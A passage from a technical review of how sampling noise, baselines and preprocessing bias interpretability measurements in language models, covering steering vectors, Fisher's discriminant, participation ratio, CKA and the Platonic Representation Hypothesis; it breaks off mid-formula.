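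An estimate can also converge quickly because the samples repeat the same wording. When Braun put an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour before each question, most vectors estimated from only 10 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the reference. But every pair in a dataset used the same two instructions, so the average converged on the effect of that wording. Testing how much the direction depends on the wording would require new instructions rather than more questions.

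Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, scale every pair difference to the same length before averaging, so that a few very long ones don't dominate the average. In Braun's data, the lengths within each dataset had a roughly bell-shaped distribution, so this scaling would probably have little effect there.

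### Why related concepts can look unrelated

Researchers often compare two estimated directions to find out whether a model represents two concepts in similar ways. Noise pulls this cosine towards zero. If the estimates have cosines r₁ and r₂ with their own true directions, and their errors are independent, then

observed cosine ≈ r₁ × r₂ × true cosine

In the case above, with 128 examples per class, r₁ and r₂ are both 0.71, so a true cosine of 0.6 appears as 0.3. A researcher could conclude that the concepts are only loosely related, when the small size of both datasets has halved the cosine.

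Charles Spearman solved the same problem for correlations between test scores in 1904. To apply this solution, a researcher splits the examples of each concept into halves and estimates a direction from each half. This gives a₁ and a₂ for one concept and b₁ and b₂ for the other. The corrected value is

average cos(aᵢ, bⱼ) / √(cos(a₁, a₂) × cos(b₁, b₂))

In the example, each half has 64 examples per class. Directions estimated from two halves of the same concept's data have a cosine of 0.33, and those from halves of different concepts have a cosine of 0.20. Dividing 0.20 by 0.33 gives about 0.6, the true value. If the same-concept cosine is close to zero, the corrected value can exceed 1, and there are too few data for any comparison. This method again requires each template and document to stay on one side of the split.

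Using the same neutral prompts for two concepts can make them look related when they aren't. Suppose a researcher computes each concept's direction by averaging the activations for 128 examples and subtracting the average for the same 128 neutral prompts. Any error in the neutral average is then part of both directions. With the same noise and separation as before, two concepts with a true cosine of 0 would have an observed cosine of about 0.25, sixteen times the typical value for random directions. Using different neutral prompts for each concept removes this bias.

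Massive activations can inflate cosines much more. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, found a cosine of 0.90 between directions for ethics and morality in Qwen2.5-7B, where one coordinate held 59% of the variance. This is not strong evidence that the two directions are nearly the same, because when Reblitz-Richardson drew random directions with the same covariance as the activations, 5% of the pairs had cosines above 0.995. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before computing the cosine reduces this effect.

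Estimated directions for the same behaviour can have low cosines because they come from different kinds of prompt, even when sampling noise is small. Braun built vectors for the same behaviours from seven kinds of prompt, and the average cosines between kinds ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. If each vector has a cosine of 0.94 with its own population direction, noise multiplies the cosines between kinds by only 0.89, and correcting for it would raise the lowest from 0.07 to 0.08. Some of the vectors came from the token before the answer and others from the answer itself, and the model computes different things at those positions.

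### When is the covariance worth inverting?

A difference of means ignores correlations between coordinates. Fisher's linear discriminant takes them into account by using the weights

w = S⁻¹(x̄_A − x̄_B)

where S is the sample covariance within the classes. If the true means and covariance were known, no classifier could do better on two Gaussian classes with the same covariance. With few samples, however, errors in S can cost more accuracy than the correlations are worth.

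For balanced classes and n larger than d, Wang and Jiang show that the accuracy of Fisher's rule approaches

Φ(√(1 − γ) × Δ² / (2√(Δ² + 4γ)))

where Δ is now the separation after whitening with the true covariance. If that covariance is the identity, a difference of means has the same accuracy without the factor √(1 − γ), so estimating the covariance can only hurt. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *High Dimensional Binary Classification under Label Shift*, extend the result to n smaller than d, where Fisher's rule needs a pseudo-inverse and the factor becomes √(γ − 1)/γ. The table uses width 4,096 and Δ = 2, for which the best possible accuracy is 84%.

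| Training examples (n) | γ | Difference of means | Fisher's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,960 | 0.1 | 83% | 82% |
| 8,192 | 0.5 | 79% | 72% |
| 4,551 | 0.9 | 77% | 59% |
| 4,096 | 1 | 76% | about 50% |
| 2,530 | 1.6 | 73% | 62% |
| 512 | 8 | 63% | 54% |

Fisher's rule gets worse as n rises from 2,530 to 4,096, and it needs about 4,900 examples to recover its earlier accuracy. As with whitening, this happens because the smallest nonzero eigenvalues of S are close to zero when n is close to d, so they dominate the inverse of S. *The Peaking Phenomenon in Semi-supervised Learning* (2016) attributes this explanation to Raudys and Duin. According to the review *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), researchers first saw such a peak in the error of this classifier, long before "double descent" became the common name for similar peaks in neural networks.

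A ridge penalty recovers most of the lost accuracy. At γ = 0.9, Wang and Jiang's formulas give 59% accuracy without a penalty, 69% with a penalty of 0.1, and 75% with a penalty of 1.

Bickel and Levina (2004), in *Some theory for Fisher’s linear discriminant function, ‘naive Bayes’, and some alternatives*, studied what happens when the number of variables grows faster than the number of samples. They prove that the worst-case error of Fisher's rule then approaches 50%. They compare it with an independence rule, which divides each coordinate by its variance and ignores all correlations. Under their assumptions, the worst-case accuracy of this rule approaches

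Φ(c√K / (1 + K))

where c is the smallest separation allowed after whitening, and K is the largest possible ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. With c = 2, this gives 84% for K = 1, 72% for K = 10 and 58% for K = 100.

Language models, however, have spectra so steep that K can be in the thousands, and the guarantee is then barely better than chance. The worst case requires an unlucky combination of strong and weak directions, so typical accuracy should be higher. Bickel and Levina also assume that the class means fade across coordinates, which lets a researcher suppress the noise in the averages. Fan and Fan show that without such an assumption, noise in the estimated means can make even the independence rule no better than guessing.

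Inverting the covariance does pay off when a strong source of irrelevant variation overlaps with the concept. For any covariance, Wang and Jiang give the accuracy of a difference of means on balanced classes as

Φ(‖δ‖² / (2√(δᵀCδ + (4/n) tr(C²))))

The term δᵀCδ is large if the activations vary a lot along the concept's direction. Suppose the variance is 100 along one nuisance direction, such as text length, and 1 in all others. Suppose also that δ is 4 units long and 45 degrees from the nuisance direction. The best possible accuracy is then 92%, but a difference of means gets only 61%, even with 40,960 examples. Fisher's rule reaches 65% with 4,551 examples, 82% with 8,192 and 91% with 40,960.

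In this example, removing the nuisance direction and then taking the difference of means works even better, giving 92% with 40,960 examples and 88% with 4,551. Strong directions are the easiest to estimate, so a researcher can often correct for them without inverting thousands of poorly estimated eigenvalues. This method would fail if the concept lay almost entirely along the nuisance direction.

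Another option is to estimate the covariance from unlabelled text. In the example, with 500 labelled examples and the true covariance, Fisher's rule would reach 74%, compared with 60% for a difference of means. But the covariance of general text may differ from the covariance within the two classes. Adding unlabelled data can also make the result worse if it brings the total number of samples close to d.

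### Weights that cancel noise

Even with unlimited data, the best weights for a classifier need not point along the signal. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with a two-channel recording. Channel 1 contains a brain signal plus a heartbeat, and channel 2 contains only the heartbeat. Subtracting channel 2 from channel 1 recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are (1, −1). A researcher who assumed that every channel with a nonzero weight carries the signal would wrongly conclude that channel 2 does.

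In another of their examples, two classes have means of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so they differ only in channel 1. The noise in the two channels is negatively correlated, and the best weights are proportional to (1, 2), with the larger weight on the channel that has no information about the class. The cosine between these weights and the true difference in means is only 0.45, and more data would not change it.

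Haufe and colleagues distinguish a filter, which extracts a signal from the data, from a pattern, which describes how the signal appears in the data. For a single filter w, the pattern is proportional to

Σw

where Σ is the covariance of the data. In the example, this turns (1, 2) back into (1, 0). Applied to Fisher's discriminant with the covariance S, it gives SS⁻¹(x̄_A − x̄_B), which is simply the difference of means. The conversion therefore corrects the interpretation of the weights but leaves all the sampling error in the class averages.

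Monitoring requires a good filter, while describing how a model represents a concept requires a pattern, as does steering meant to imitate the natural change between classes. Nguyen and Leng note that probe weights steered models towards truthfulness much less well than differences between activations did. The distinction between filters and patterns may explain this result. It also means that a low cosine between a logistic probe and a difference of means doesn't imply that either is wrong.

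Braun also trained Fisher's discriminant and logistic regression on 500 positive and 500 negative activations per dataset. Both separated the classes almost completely, even for behaviours that were hard to steer. But Braun measured the separation on the training activations, and a probe at width 4,096 can easily memorise 1,000 examples.

### Does successful steering confirm a direction?

People often answer these doubts with a causal test, in which they add the vector to the activations and check whether the model's behaviour changes as intended. If it does, that is good evidence that the vector overlaps with something causal, but it doesn't tightly constrain the angle between them.

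Suppose a vector has a cosine of 0.5 with the true direction. At twice the strength, it moves the activations as far along that direction as the exact vector would. It also moves them 1.7 times as far in an orthogonal direction, but this extra movement has no visible effect if later layers are insensitive to it. Researchers usually tune the strength, so they may never notice the error.

In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked four models whether a behaviour was taboo, normal or expected in a given setting, with A, B and C as the possible answers. They built steering vectors from the differences between pairs of these prompts, and the vectors shifted the answers as intended. They then kept the vectors fixed and changed which letter stood for which answer. In all five rearrangements, the effect followed the original letters more than the meanings.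 In one, the shift on a log-likelihood scale was 3.00 towards the original letter and −0.33 towards the intended meaning.

The component of each vector along directions that change the model's preference between letters had only 15.4% of the squared length but retained 96.3% of the effect. Its cosine with the full vector was only 0.39. Gao and colleagues had already subtracted the effect of random vectors of the same length, so a random control would not have revealed the problem. On a dataset of moral judgements, however, the effect followed the meanings more.

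Some of Braun's vectors from different kinds of prompt were nearly orthogonal, but all of them shifted the answers as intended on average, and none was clearly best. So nobody could have identified one of them as the correct direction from behaviour alone.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, go further and argue that behaviour can never identify a unique steering vector. If adding v₀ has no effect on the output, then v and v + v₀ produce the same output. But their proof uses a linear approximation around a single prompt, and a vector that has no effect on one prompt may affect another.

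Their experiments are also weaker than they seem. Adding random orthogonal vectors of length 1 hardly changed the results, but this is informative only if the steering vector is not much longer than 1. The cosines between differences of means from 50 pairs and principal components from the same pairs ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the differences in behaviour were small. A likely explanation is that neither kind of vector had much effect at that strength.

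### Reliability and random controls

Steering can also fail on many individual inputs even when the average direction is estimated precisely. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that steering moved 29% to 43% of test samples in the opposite of the intended direction, depending on the kind of prompt. The vectors were estimated from 250 pairs, so sampling error is unlikely to be the main reason. Steering worked better for behaviours whose pair differences pointed in similar directions.

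The average of many differences can be close to the population direction even when the single differences are not. If single differences have a typical cosine of 0.18 with the population direction, the average of 250 has a cosine of about 0.94 with it. Collecting more pairs makes the average more precise, but it doesn't change how consistently the model represents the behaviour across inputs.

When the starting sample is small, more pairs help. In *What Can We Actually Steer?*, vectors from small datasets worked best at low steering strengths, while those from larger datasets kept improving as the strength increased. This is consistent with the error formula, because scaling up a noisy vector also scales up its noise.

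Random directions are a useful control, but steering with one can still change a model's output. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) used a probe's direction to steer an OLMo model towards or away from a category of story events labelled "social". A random direction lowered the frequency of that category by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at a higher one. At the lower strength, the probe's direction had much larger effects of +23.7 and −17.8 points relative to the random direction. The study used only one random direction, and the paper notes that others might behave differently.

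A control can also overturn a result. Reblitz-Richardson found that steering Llama 3.1 8B along a harmfulness direction reversed 23% of its decisions to comply or refuse. In a later test against 20 random directions of the same length, the harmfulness direction reversed no decisions, while the most disruptive random directions reversed more than half of the decisions close to the boundary. Yet the harmfulness direction moved every score towards safety, while the random ones pushed scores towards zero. The number of reversals was a poor measure because a direction could score highly just by disrupting the model.

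*Angular Steering* (2025) steers models by rotating their activations within a plane, and one of its experiments replaced one of the plane's two axes with a random direction. Control over refusals became noticeably worse in most models but remained robust in Qwen2.5-7B. How much error steering tolerates therefore depends on the model, and successful steering in one model is weak evidence about the accuracy of a direction in another.

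Steering can provide better evidence about the angle if the researcher fixes the vector's length and varies the sample size. For small interventions, the effect of a unit vector should be roughly proportional to its cosine with the direction that affects the behaviour. In the example with a separation of 8, going from 128 to 512 examples per class raises the cosine from 0.71 to 0.89, so the effect should grow by about 26%. If split-half estimates improve that much but the effect doesn't grow to match, the behaviour probably depends on something other than the direction the researcher meant to estimate.

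## Do measures of dimension and similarity hold up with few samples?

Researchers often summarise a whole layer in one number instead of looking for single directions. This number can be a count of the dimensions the activations use or a score for how similar two networks' activations are. The usual formulas for both add up squares, so sampling errors of either sign increase the total instead of cancelling.

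### How many dimensions does a layer use?

The participation ratio is a soft count of the dimensions in use:

PR = (∑ⱼ λⱼ)² / ∑ⱼ λⱼ²

If D eigenvalues of the covariance are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is D. An extra eigenvalue close to zero barely changes it. Since sampling noise spreads the eigenvalues out, it inflates the sum of squares and makes the ratio too small. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that with P inputs and Q neurons the naive estimate follows

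1/PR_naive ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/D

where D is the true value. They assume that all three numbers are large and that the activation vectors have similar lengths.

With 100 inputs, 4,096 neurons and a true value of 100, the right-hand side is 0.0202, so the estimate is about 49. The bias also hides differences between layers, because the estimate can't exceed the number of inputs. With the same 100 inputs, true values of 500 and 2,000 would appear as 82 and 93. Unequal sample sizes can also make equal values look different. If two concepts both have a true value of 100, but one has 50 examples and the other has 500, the estimates are 33 and 82.

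The bias comes from comparing inputs with themselves. The sum of squared eigenvalues is proportional to the average squared inner product over all pairs of inputs, including each input paired with itself. The squared inner product is about D times as large for these self-pairs as for pairs of different inputs. With 100 inputs and D = 100, the 100 self-pairs add about as much as the 9,900 other pairs, which doubles the denominator and halves the estimate.

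Chun and colleagues correct this bias by averaging only over distinct indices, so no term uses the same input or neuron twice where the formula requires two different ones. Subtracting the mean adds more inputs to each term, so the full formula uses up to four different inputs per term. This makes the numerator and denominator unbiased, although their ratio is still slightly biased. On artificial data with 50 true dimensions and added noise, the corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes.

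Correcting for neurons matters for brain recordings, which capture only some of the cells in a region. In a language model, a researcher can read every coordinate of a layer, so only the inputs are sampled. Chun and colleagues confirmed this on a Llama 3 model of width 4,096, using the last token of 483 sentences in each of nine languages. Correcting for neurons alone did no better than the naive estimate, while correcting for inputs alone did as well as correcting for both.

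With a tenth of the sentences, about 48 per language, the naive estimate was far too low at every layer, but it still rose towards the middle layers and then fell. The corrected estimate also showed finer differences between layers. If every layer has the same inputs, the naive estimate may be good enough for finding roughly where dimension peaks, but not for stating how high the peak is.

Averaging over distinct rows only works if those rows are independent. If a dataset contained each of 100 inputs ten times, the corrected estimate would be about 53 instead of 100, because it would count copies as different inputs. A simple remedy is to leave out every pair of tokens from the same document. Massive activations can make the true participation ratio low, which no correction for sample size will change. If one coordinate has variance 1,000 and the other 4,095 have variance 1, the true ratio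 is only 26.

### Why unrelated networks look similar

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) scores how similarly two networks represent the same n inputs. It is high when inputs that are close together in one network are also close together in the other. Let X and Y contain the centred activations, with one row per input. The linear version is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is 1 if the two sets of activations differ only by a rotation and a change of scale. With unlimited inputs, it would be 0 for unrelated networks.

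Now suppose that X and Y are unrelated, that both have width d, and that all their entries are independent with variance 1. Each of the d² entries of XᵀY is a sum of n random products, so it has variance n, and the squares add up to about nd². The off-diagonal entries of XᵀX contribute about nd² in the same way. Its d diagonal entries are each about n, which adds another n²d. The score is therefore about

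nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (n + d)

When activations are isotropic, with width d = 4,096 and n = 1,024 inputs, two unrelated networks have a measured CKA of 0.8, so real similarity can raise the score by at most 0.2. A true CKA of c gives a score of about (d + cn)/(n + d), so a true value of 0.25 appears as 0.85.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give a version that holds for any spectrum. If a researcher randomly re-pairs the inputs of the two networks, the expected score is exactly

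√(PR_X × PR_Y) / (n − 1)

where both participation ratios are the naive ones. For isotropic activations, this is d/(n + d) again. For a population of width 4,096 with eigenvalues proportional to 1/j, the naive participation ratio at 1,024 inputs is about 46, and the chance score is only 0.045. Width alone is thus a poor guide to how much chance inflates CKA in a real layer.

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) recommends a debiased version of CKA. It removes the diagonal of each matrix of inner products between inputs, which again leaves out self-pairs, and adjusts for the centring. Murphy and colleagues compared a random matrix of 1,024 samples and 1,024 features with others that had between 10 and 250,000 features. Ordinary CKA rose with the number of features, while the debiased score stayed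 near zero.

They also compared two image classifiers with brain recordings of people looking at pictures. Shuffling the recordings so they no longer matched the pictures left ordinary CKA unchanged for magnetoencephalography (MEG) and lowered it only slightly for functional MRI. The debiased score was zero for all shuffled data. For the matched data, it was slightly positive for functional MRI but still zero for MEG, so the apparent similarity to the MEG recordings was entirely an artefact.

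Debiased CKA has the opposite fault when the neurons are a sample too. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that it then multiplies the true value by about

1 / √((1 + (D_X − 1)/Q_X)(1 + (D_Y − 1)/Q_Y))

where D is each network's true participation ratio and Q the number of neurons observed. Two perfectly aligned populations with 300 dimensions and 200 recorded neurons each would score 0.40 instead of 1. The denominator compares each population with itself, so the same neurons appear twice there but not in the numerator. The remedy is to leave out those repeats as well, which requires the activations themselves and not just their inner products. For a language model with all coordinates available, the ordinary debiased version is enough, unless a researcher keeps only a random subset of coordinates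 to save memory.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

These biases matter most for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a well-known claim that as networks become more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if some learn from images and others from text. Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed it in 2024. They gave captions to language models and the matching images to vision models, and found that better language models had representations more similar to those of the vision models.

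More capable models are usually wider and deeper. Extra width can raise the score that every pair of layers gets by chance, and extra depth gives researchers more pairs to choose from when they report the highest score. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) repeated the test with corrections for both effects. They used the original design of 1,024 image–caption pairs from Wikipedia, with 12 language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families and 17 vision models from five families, giving 204 pairs of models with d/n between 0.19 and 8.

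To find the chance level, they shuffled which caption belonged to which image and recomputed the score several hundred times. If s is the real score and τ is the level that only 5% of shuffled scores exceed, the calibrated score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. In the isotropic example, a raw score of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80 becomes 0.25, which is the true value. To correct for the choice of layers, they applied each shuffle to all layers at once, took the maximum over all pairs of layers, and set τ from these maxima.

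They then measured how strongly each score rose with the capability of the language model. The table gives the correlations.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a Gaussian kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (fit after the best rotation), on one vision family | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared neighbours, 10 nearest | 0.85 | 0.84 |
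| Shared neighbours, 100 nearest | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Calibration sharply weakens the trend for the global measures, which use the inner products or distances between all inputs, but hardly changes it for shared neighbours, a local measure. For each image–caption pair, this measure finds the k nearest captions according to the language model and the k nearest images according to the vision model, and computes the fraction that match. With n pairs, two unrelated networks share an average fraction of k/(n − 1), regardless of width. This is about 0.01 here for k = 10, so there is little similarity due to chance for calibration to remove.

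Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on local neighbourhoods, and they call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, not a refutation. A comparison of language models with video models gave the same pattern. Calibration removed most of the evidence that global similarity grows with capability, but all 204 pairs of image and language models remained significantly more similar than chance, even on the global measures.

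Their further claim, that inputs have similar neighbours in different networks but not similar distances from one another, has weaker support. It relies on CKA with a very narrow Gaussian kernel, for which most pairs of models scored no better than chance. But the raw scores were close to 1 for all pairs, probably because the kernel was so narrow that each input counted as similar only to itself, and such a test could hardly detect similarity in distances.

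The original argument for the Platonic hypothesis also depended less on CKA than these results might suggest. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) note in *Back into Plato's Cave* that Huh and colleagues found only a weak trend with CKA and used shared neighbours instead. The main evidence for the hypothesis therefore passed the calibration test.

### Neighbours in larger datasets

Koepke and colleagues tested that evidence by adding more images and captions. For the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA 3B, the share of their 10 nearest neighbours that matched fell from 13.5% among 1,024 image-caption pairs to 0.8% among 15 million. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data still shared 35% to 62% of their neighbours in the larger collections, so the size of the collection alone doesn't explain the drop.

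In a sample of 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbors are the closest 1%, and they may share only a broad category with it. With 15 million items, the ten nearest are near matches, and the closest ones differ between the two networks. Agreement stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues increased the number of neighbors, k, in proportion to the sample size, n, using k = n/100. With a million pairs, more capable language models no longer matched the vision model more closely at k = 10, but they did at k = n/100.

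Debiased CKA approaches a fixed population value as n grows, but the share of matching neighbours at a fixed k measures agreement at a finer scale with every added input. A larger sample therefore changes what the score measures as well as its precision. Shi and colleagues found the same decline with captioned photographs, where the typical score at k = 10 fell from 0.091 with 256 photographs to 0.0085 with 16,384. Scores for k = 10 and k = 100 differed by no more than 4% when k/n was the same. Results from studies with different numbers of inputs should therefore be compared at equal k/n.

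On images from ImageNet with long captions, Koepke and colleagues also compared how vision and language models rank the distances between all pairs of images. The rank correlation was 0.75 with only the three strongest principal components of each model and 0.55 with all of them. Vision models agreed closely with one another with all components included, as did language models, so the weaker components contain structure that the two kinds of model organise differently, not just sampling noise, which would also lower the correlation.

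The trend itself may also be levelling off. Koepke and colleagues evaluated 55 language models, including recent ones. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models showed less similarity than the old trend predicted. The trend partly continued on tests closer to next-word prediction.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) looks for global agreement between two models by comparing their minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree connects all the inputs with the smallest total length of links. The paper treats the tree as global structure because it has to connect every input. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links that vision and language models share join an input to its nearest neighbour, so the overlap between trees is mostly another measure of local agreement.

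### Does calibration remove too much?

Shi and colleagues also dispute the result for CKA. The chance score of a pair of layers depends on their participation ratios, so the highest chance score may come from different layers than the highest real score. Suppose the best-matching layers of a small model score 0.30, and the highest chance score for any pair of layers is 0.10. The calibrated maximum is then 0.22. If these figures are 0.35 and 0.20 in a larger model, the calibrated maximum is 0.19. Similarity appears to fall because some other layer uses more dimensions, even if the chance score of the best-matching layers hasn't changed.

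They measured the trend with model size separately in four families of language models, and calibration had very different effects on it.

| Family | Correlation of CKA with size | After calibrating the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the highest chance score. When Shi and colleagues compared layers chosen in advance, at the middle or end of each model, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

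The criticism is sound, but it doesn't establish convergence. Calibrating the maximum is valid for testing whether any pair of layers matches better than chance, but less suitable for comparing how well models of different sizes match. However, this comparison includes only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. Calibrating every pair of layers before taking the maximum also reversed the trend for LLaMA-1, a result Shi and colleagues had not predicted.

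The two papers also disagree about debiased CKA, which has a chance score of zero in every layer. Gröger and colleagues found that calibration reduced its correlation with capability from 0.65 to −0.01, while Shi and colleagues found that calibration changed its correlation with size by at most 0.06 in any family. Shi and colleagues also prove that shuffled debiased scores have a standard deviation of about √2/n, or 0.0014 for 1,024 pairs. Even the maximum over a thousand pairs of layers should be only around 0.01, and subtracting so little from every score would rarely erase a strong trend. One paper pooled all the families and the other analysed each separately, but this alone doesn't explain why calibration had such different effects.

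Preprocessing can affect results as much as calibration does. The original design clips extreme activation values before scaling each vector to length 1. For the middle layers of BLOOMZ, Shi and colleagues found that model size correlated with CKA at 0.70 and with shared neighbours at 0.84, after subtracting the average shuffled score. Without clipping, the correlations were −1.00 and −0.92. Massive activations are a plausible cause, since a few huge coordinates can determine both the inner products and the nearest neighbours. The trend in local similarity, which calibration left intact, can also depend on how a researcher treats outliers.

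The researchers who proposed the hypothesis do not appear to have published a reply to Gröger and colleagues. Koepke and colleagues thank Isola for discussing their disagreements openly. In later work on a different question, *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) compared language and vision models on 1,024 Wikipedia pairs with debiased CKA. They used the final layer by default instead of searching for the best one, and included a control with shuffled pairs. The CKA score was 0.410 when they averaged a language model's activations over the text it generated about an image, and 0.184 when they averaged over the prompt.

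## What is a fair random baseline?

Gröger and colleagues calibrated their similarity scores by shuffling which caption belonged to which image. The shuffled pairs are a null, a version of the data or model in which a researcher has destroyed the structure of interest to see what results the method gives without it. A null usually destroys other things too, and if these include something that almost every layer has, such as a steep spectrum, a result can beat the null for that reason alone.

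Researchers who study activations mostly use six kinds of null.

| Null | What it keeps | What it destroys | Claim it can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The activations and the class sizes | The link between activations and labels | A probe predicts the labels better than chance |
| Shuffled columns | The values in each coordinate | Correlations between coordinates | The coordinates vary together |
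| Isotropic random directions | The length of a vector | Any relation to the data | The effect needs more than a vector of this length |
| Directions with the data's covariance | The length, and the tendency to follow high-variance directions | Any link to the concept | The direction matters more than a typical direction of variation |
| True eigenvalues with random eigenvectors | The spectrum | The directions that the eigenvalues belong to | The particular eigenvectors matter |
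| Random weights | The architecture and much information about the input | Everything the network learned | Training made a property easier to read |

Acharya and colleagues' fake whitening map combined true eigenvalues with random eigenvectors. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks are a form of label shuffling.

A column-shuffled baseline is easy to beat because the coordinates of real activations are nearly always correlated, so it is more useful for measuring the size of the difference. Reblitz-Richardson measured the participation ratio of four chat models' activations at the control token just before the reply, where the model's decision to refuse can be read. The ratio was 4% to 8% of its value after column shuffling. For three of the models, the shuffled values were between about 200 and 225, close to the limit of 239 set by the 240 texts, so a larger sample would probably widen the gap.

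Neuroscientists have also had to decide which properties of the data a null should keep. *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* examines how stable a neural representation is over time. Low dimensionality limits how much a representation can change, and smoothness limits how quickly it can change. Shuffling time points keeps the dimensionality but destroys the smoothness, while shuffling task conditions does the reverse. The goal was therefore to generate artificial data with both properties.

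*Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* uses three increasingly strict random baselines. The first keeps the average activity and the covariance across time, the second also keeps the covariance across neural dimensions, and the third also keeps the covariance across stimuli. If a result disappears once the baseline includes the covariance across neural dimensions, that covariance is enough to explain it. The same approach would work for activations, with token positions in place of time and texts in place of stimuli.

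### From random results to a p-value

Suppose a researcher computes a score on the real data and on B independent draws from a null, and b of the null scores are at least as large as the real one. The Monte Carlo p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

If the real data were another draw from the null, the real score would be equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in a ranking with the scores of B null draws. If three of 99 null draws score at least as high as the real data, p is (3 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.04. The 1 added in the numerator counts the real score itself, so p cannot fall below 1/(B + 1).

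Some studies calculate the p-value without adding 1 to both the count and the number of draws. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* draws 1,000 random subspaces and uses the fraction that are more extreme than the real one as the p-value. If none are, the p-value is zero, although 1,000 draws cannot support a value below about 0.001. The error is tiny here, but with 20 draws it would turn 0.048 into zero.

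The formula is valid only if the null goes through the same procedure as the real data. If the researcher picked the best of 32 layers, they must repeat that search for every null draw. The shuffle must also preserve the dependence between samples. Suppose 1,000 prompts come from ten templates, five per class. Shuffling the labels of single prompts would treat them as independent and make the null scores too similar to one another, so the researcher should shuffle the labels of whole templates. There are only 252 ways to assign five of the ten templates to the positive class, and a probe does equally well if every label is reversed, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/252 ≈ 0.008, however many prompts each template produces. With six templates, three per class, it is 0.1, so no result could be significant at the usual 5% level.

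*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) uses two nulls that test different claims. It studies models that place images and captions in a shared space. For a negated caption such as "not a dog", it removes the component of the caption's vector along "dog" and tests whether the remainder can pick out suitable images. The remainder scored an AUROC of 0.65, at the 80th percentile of random vectors, which the paper calls a weak signal rather than noise. For a typical concept, a fifth of the random vectors did at least as well, so the evidence for any single concept is poor. A similar result across all 77 concepts would be significant if the concepts were independent.

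Swapping remainders between concepts, such as using the "dog" remainder for "cat", eliminated the effect, so the effect depends on matching each remainder to its own concept. A comparison with random vectors could not have shown this, because a direction shared by all negated captions might also beat random vectors.

### Random directions

An isotropic random direction consists of d independent Gaussian numbers, scaled to the length of the vector under test. It is a suitable control for the claim that an effect requires more than a disturbance of that size.

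*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses random directions as a baseline when testing whether models can report where in the input someone has added a concept vector to their activations. With random directions of the same length, the models named the right position in 0.84% of trials for Qwen, 6.71% for LLaMA and 0% for Gemma, far less often than with concept vectors. The 180,000 random-direction trials per model used only 600 directions, so 600 is a better guide to how well the study sampled the possible directions.

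The result rules out length as the explanation, but not variance. Activations vary more along concept vectors than along random directions, and a network may treat high-variance directions differently whatever they represent. *From Stories to Features* (2026) measures how much each layer's MLP shrinks or amplifies an activation along a given direction. In block 10, the gain was −0.34 for random directions, −0.19 for concept vectors and about −0.08 for the main principal axes, where negative values mean shrinkage. A researcher who uses an isotropic control could therefore mistake an effect of variance for an effect of meaning.

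Using isotropic random directions as the baseline can also make an effect look very large. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) removed concept directions from the activations of 29 language models. This reduced the separation between texts with and without the concept by an average of 66.3%, compared with 0.07% for random directions. Henry declines to treat the ratio of about 950 as an effect size, because the random figure is roughly 1/d, so the ratio grows with the width d. This baseline is also very easy to beat. A direction with a cosine of only 0.1 with the difference of means would reduce the separation by about 0.5%, seven times as much as a random direction.

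Other comparisons in the same paper use baselines that fit their claims better. For example, Henry reports that concept directions rotate across a range of layers, with an average cosine of 0.285 between the start and the end. The baseline is 0.970, Henry's estimate of what the cosine would be if estimation noise were the only source of difference.

Henry also found that probing just after this rotation worked better than probing at the layer with the strongest separation in 341 of 493 cases. But it worked better than probing control layers at a similar depth in only 263 cases (53%), which is indistinguishable from chance. The original advantage therefore came from probing later in the network and had little to do with where the rotation stopped.

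### Matching the covariance

A stricter null draws random directions that vary in the same way as the activations:

r = C^(1/2) g

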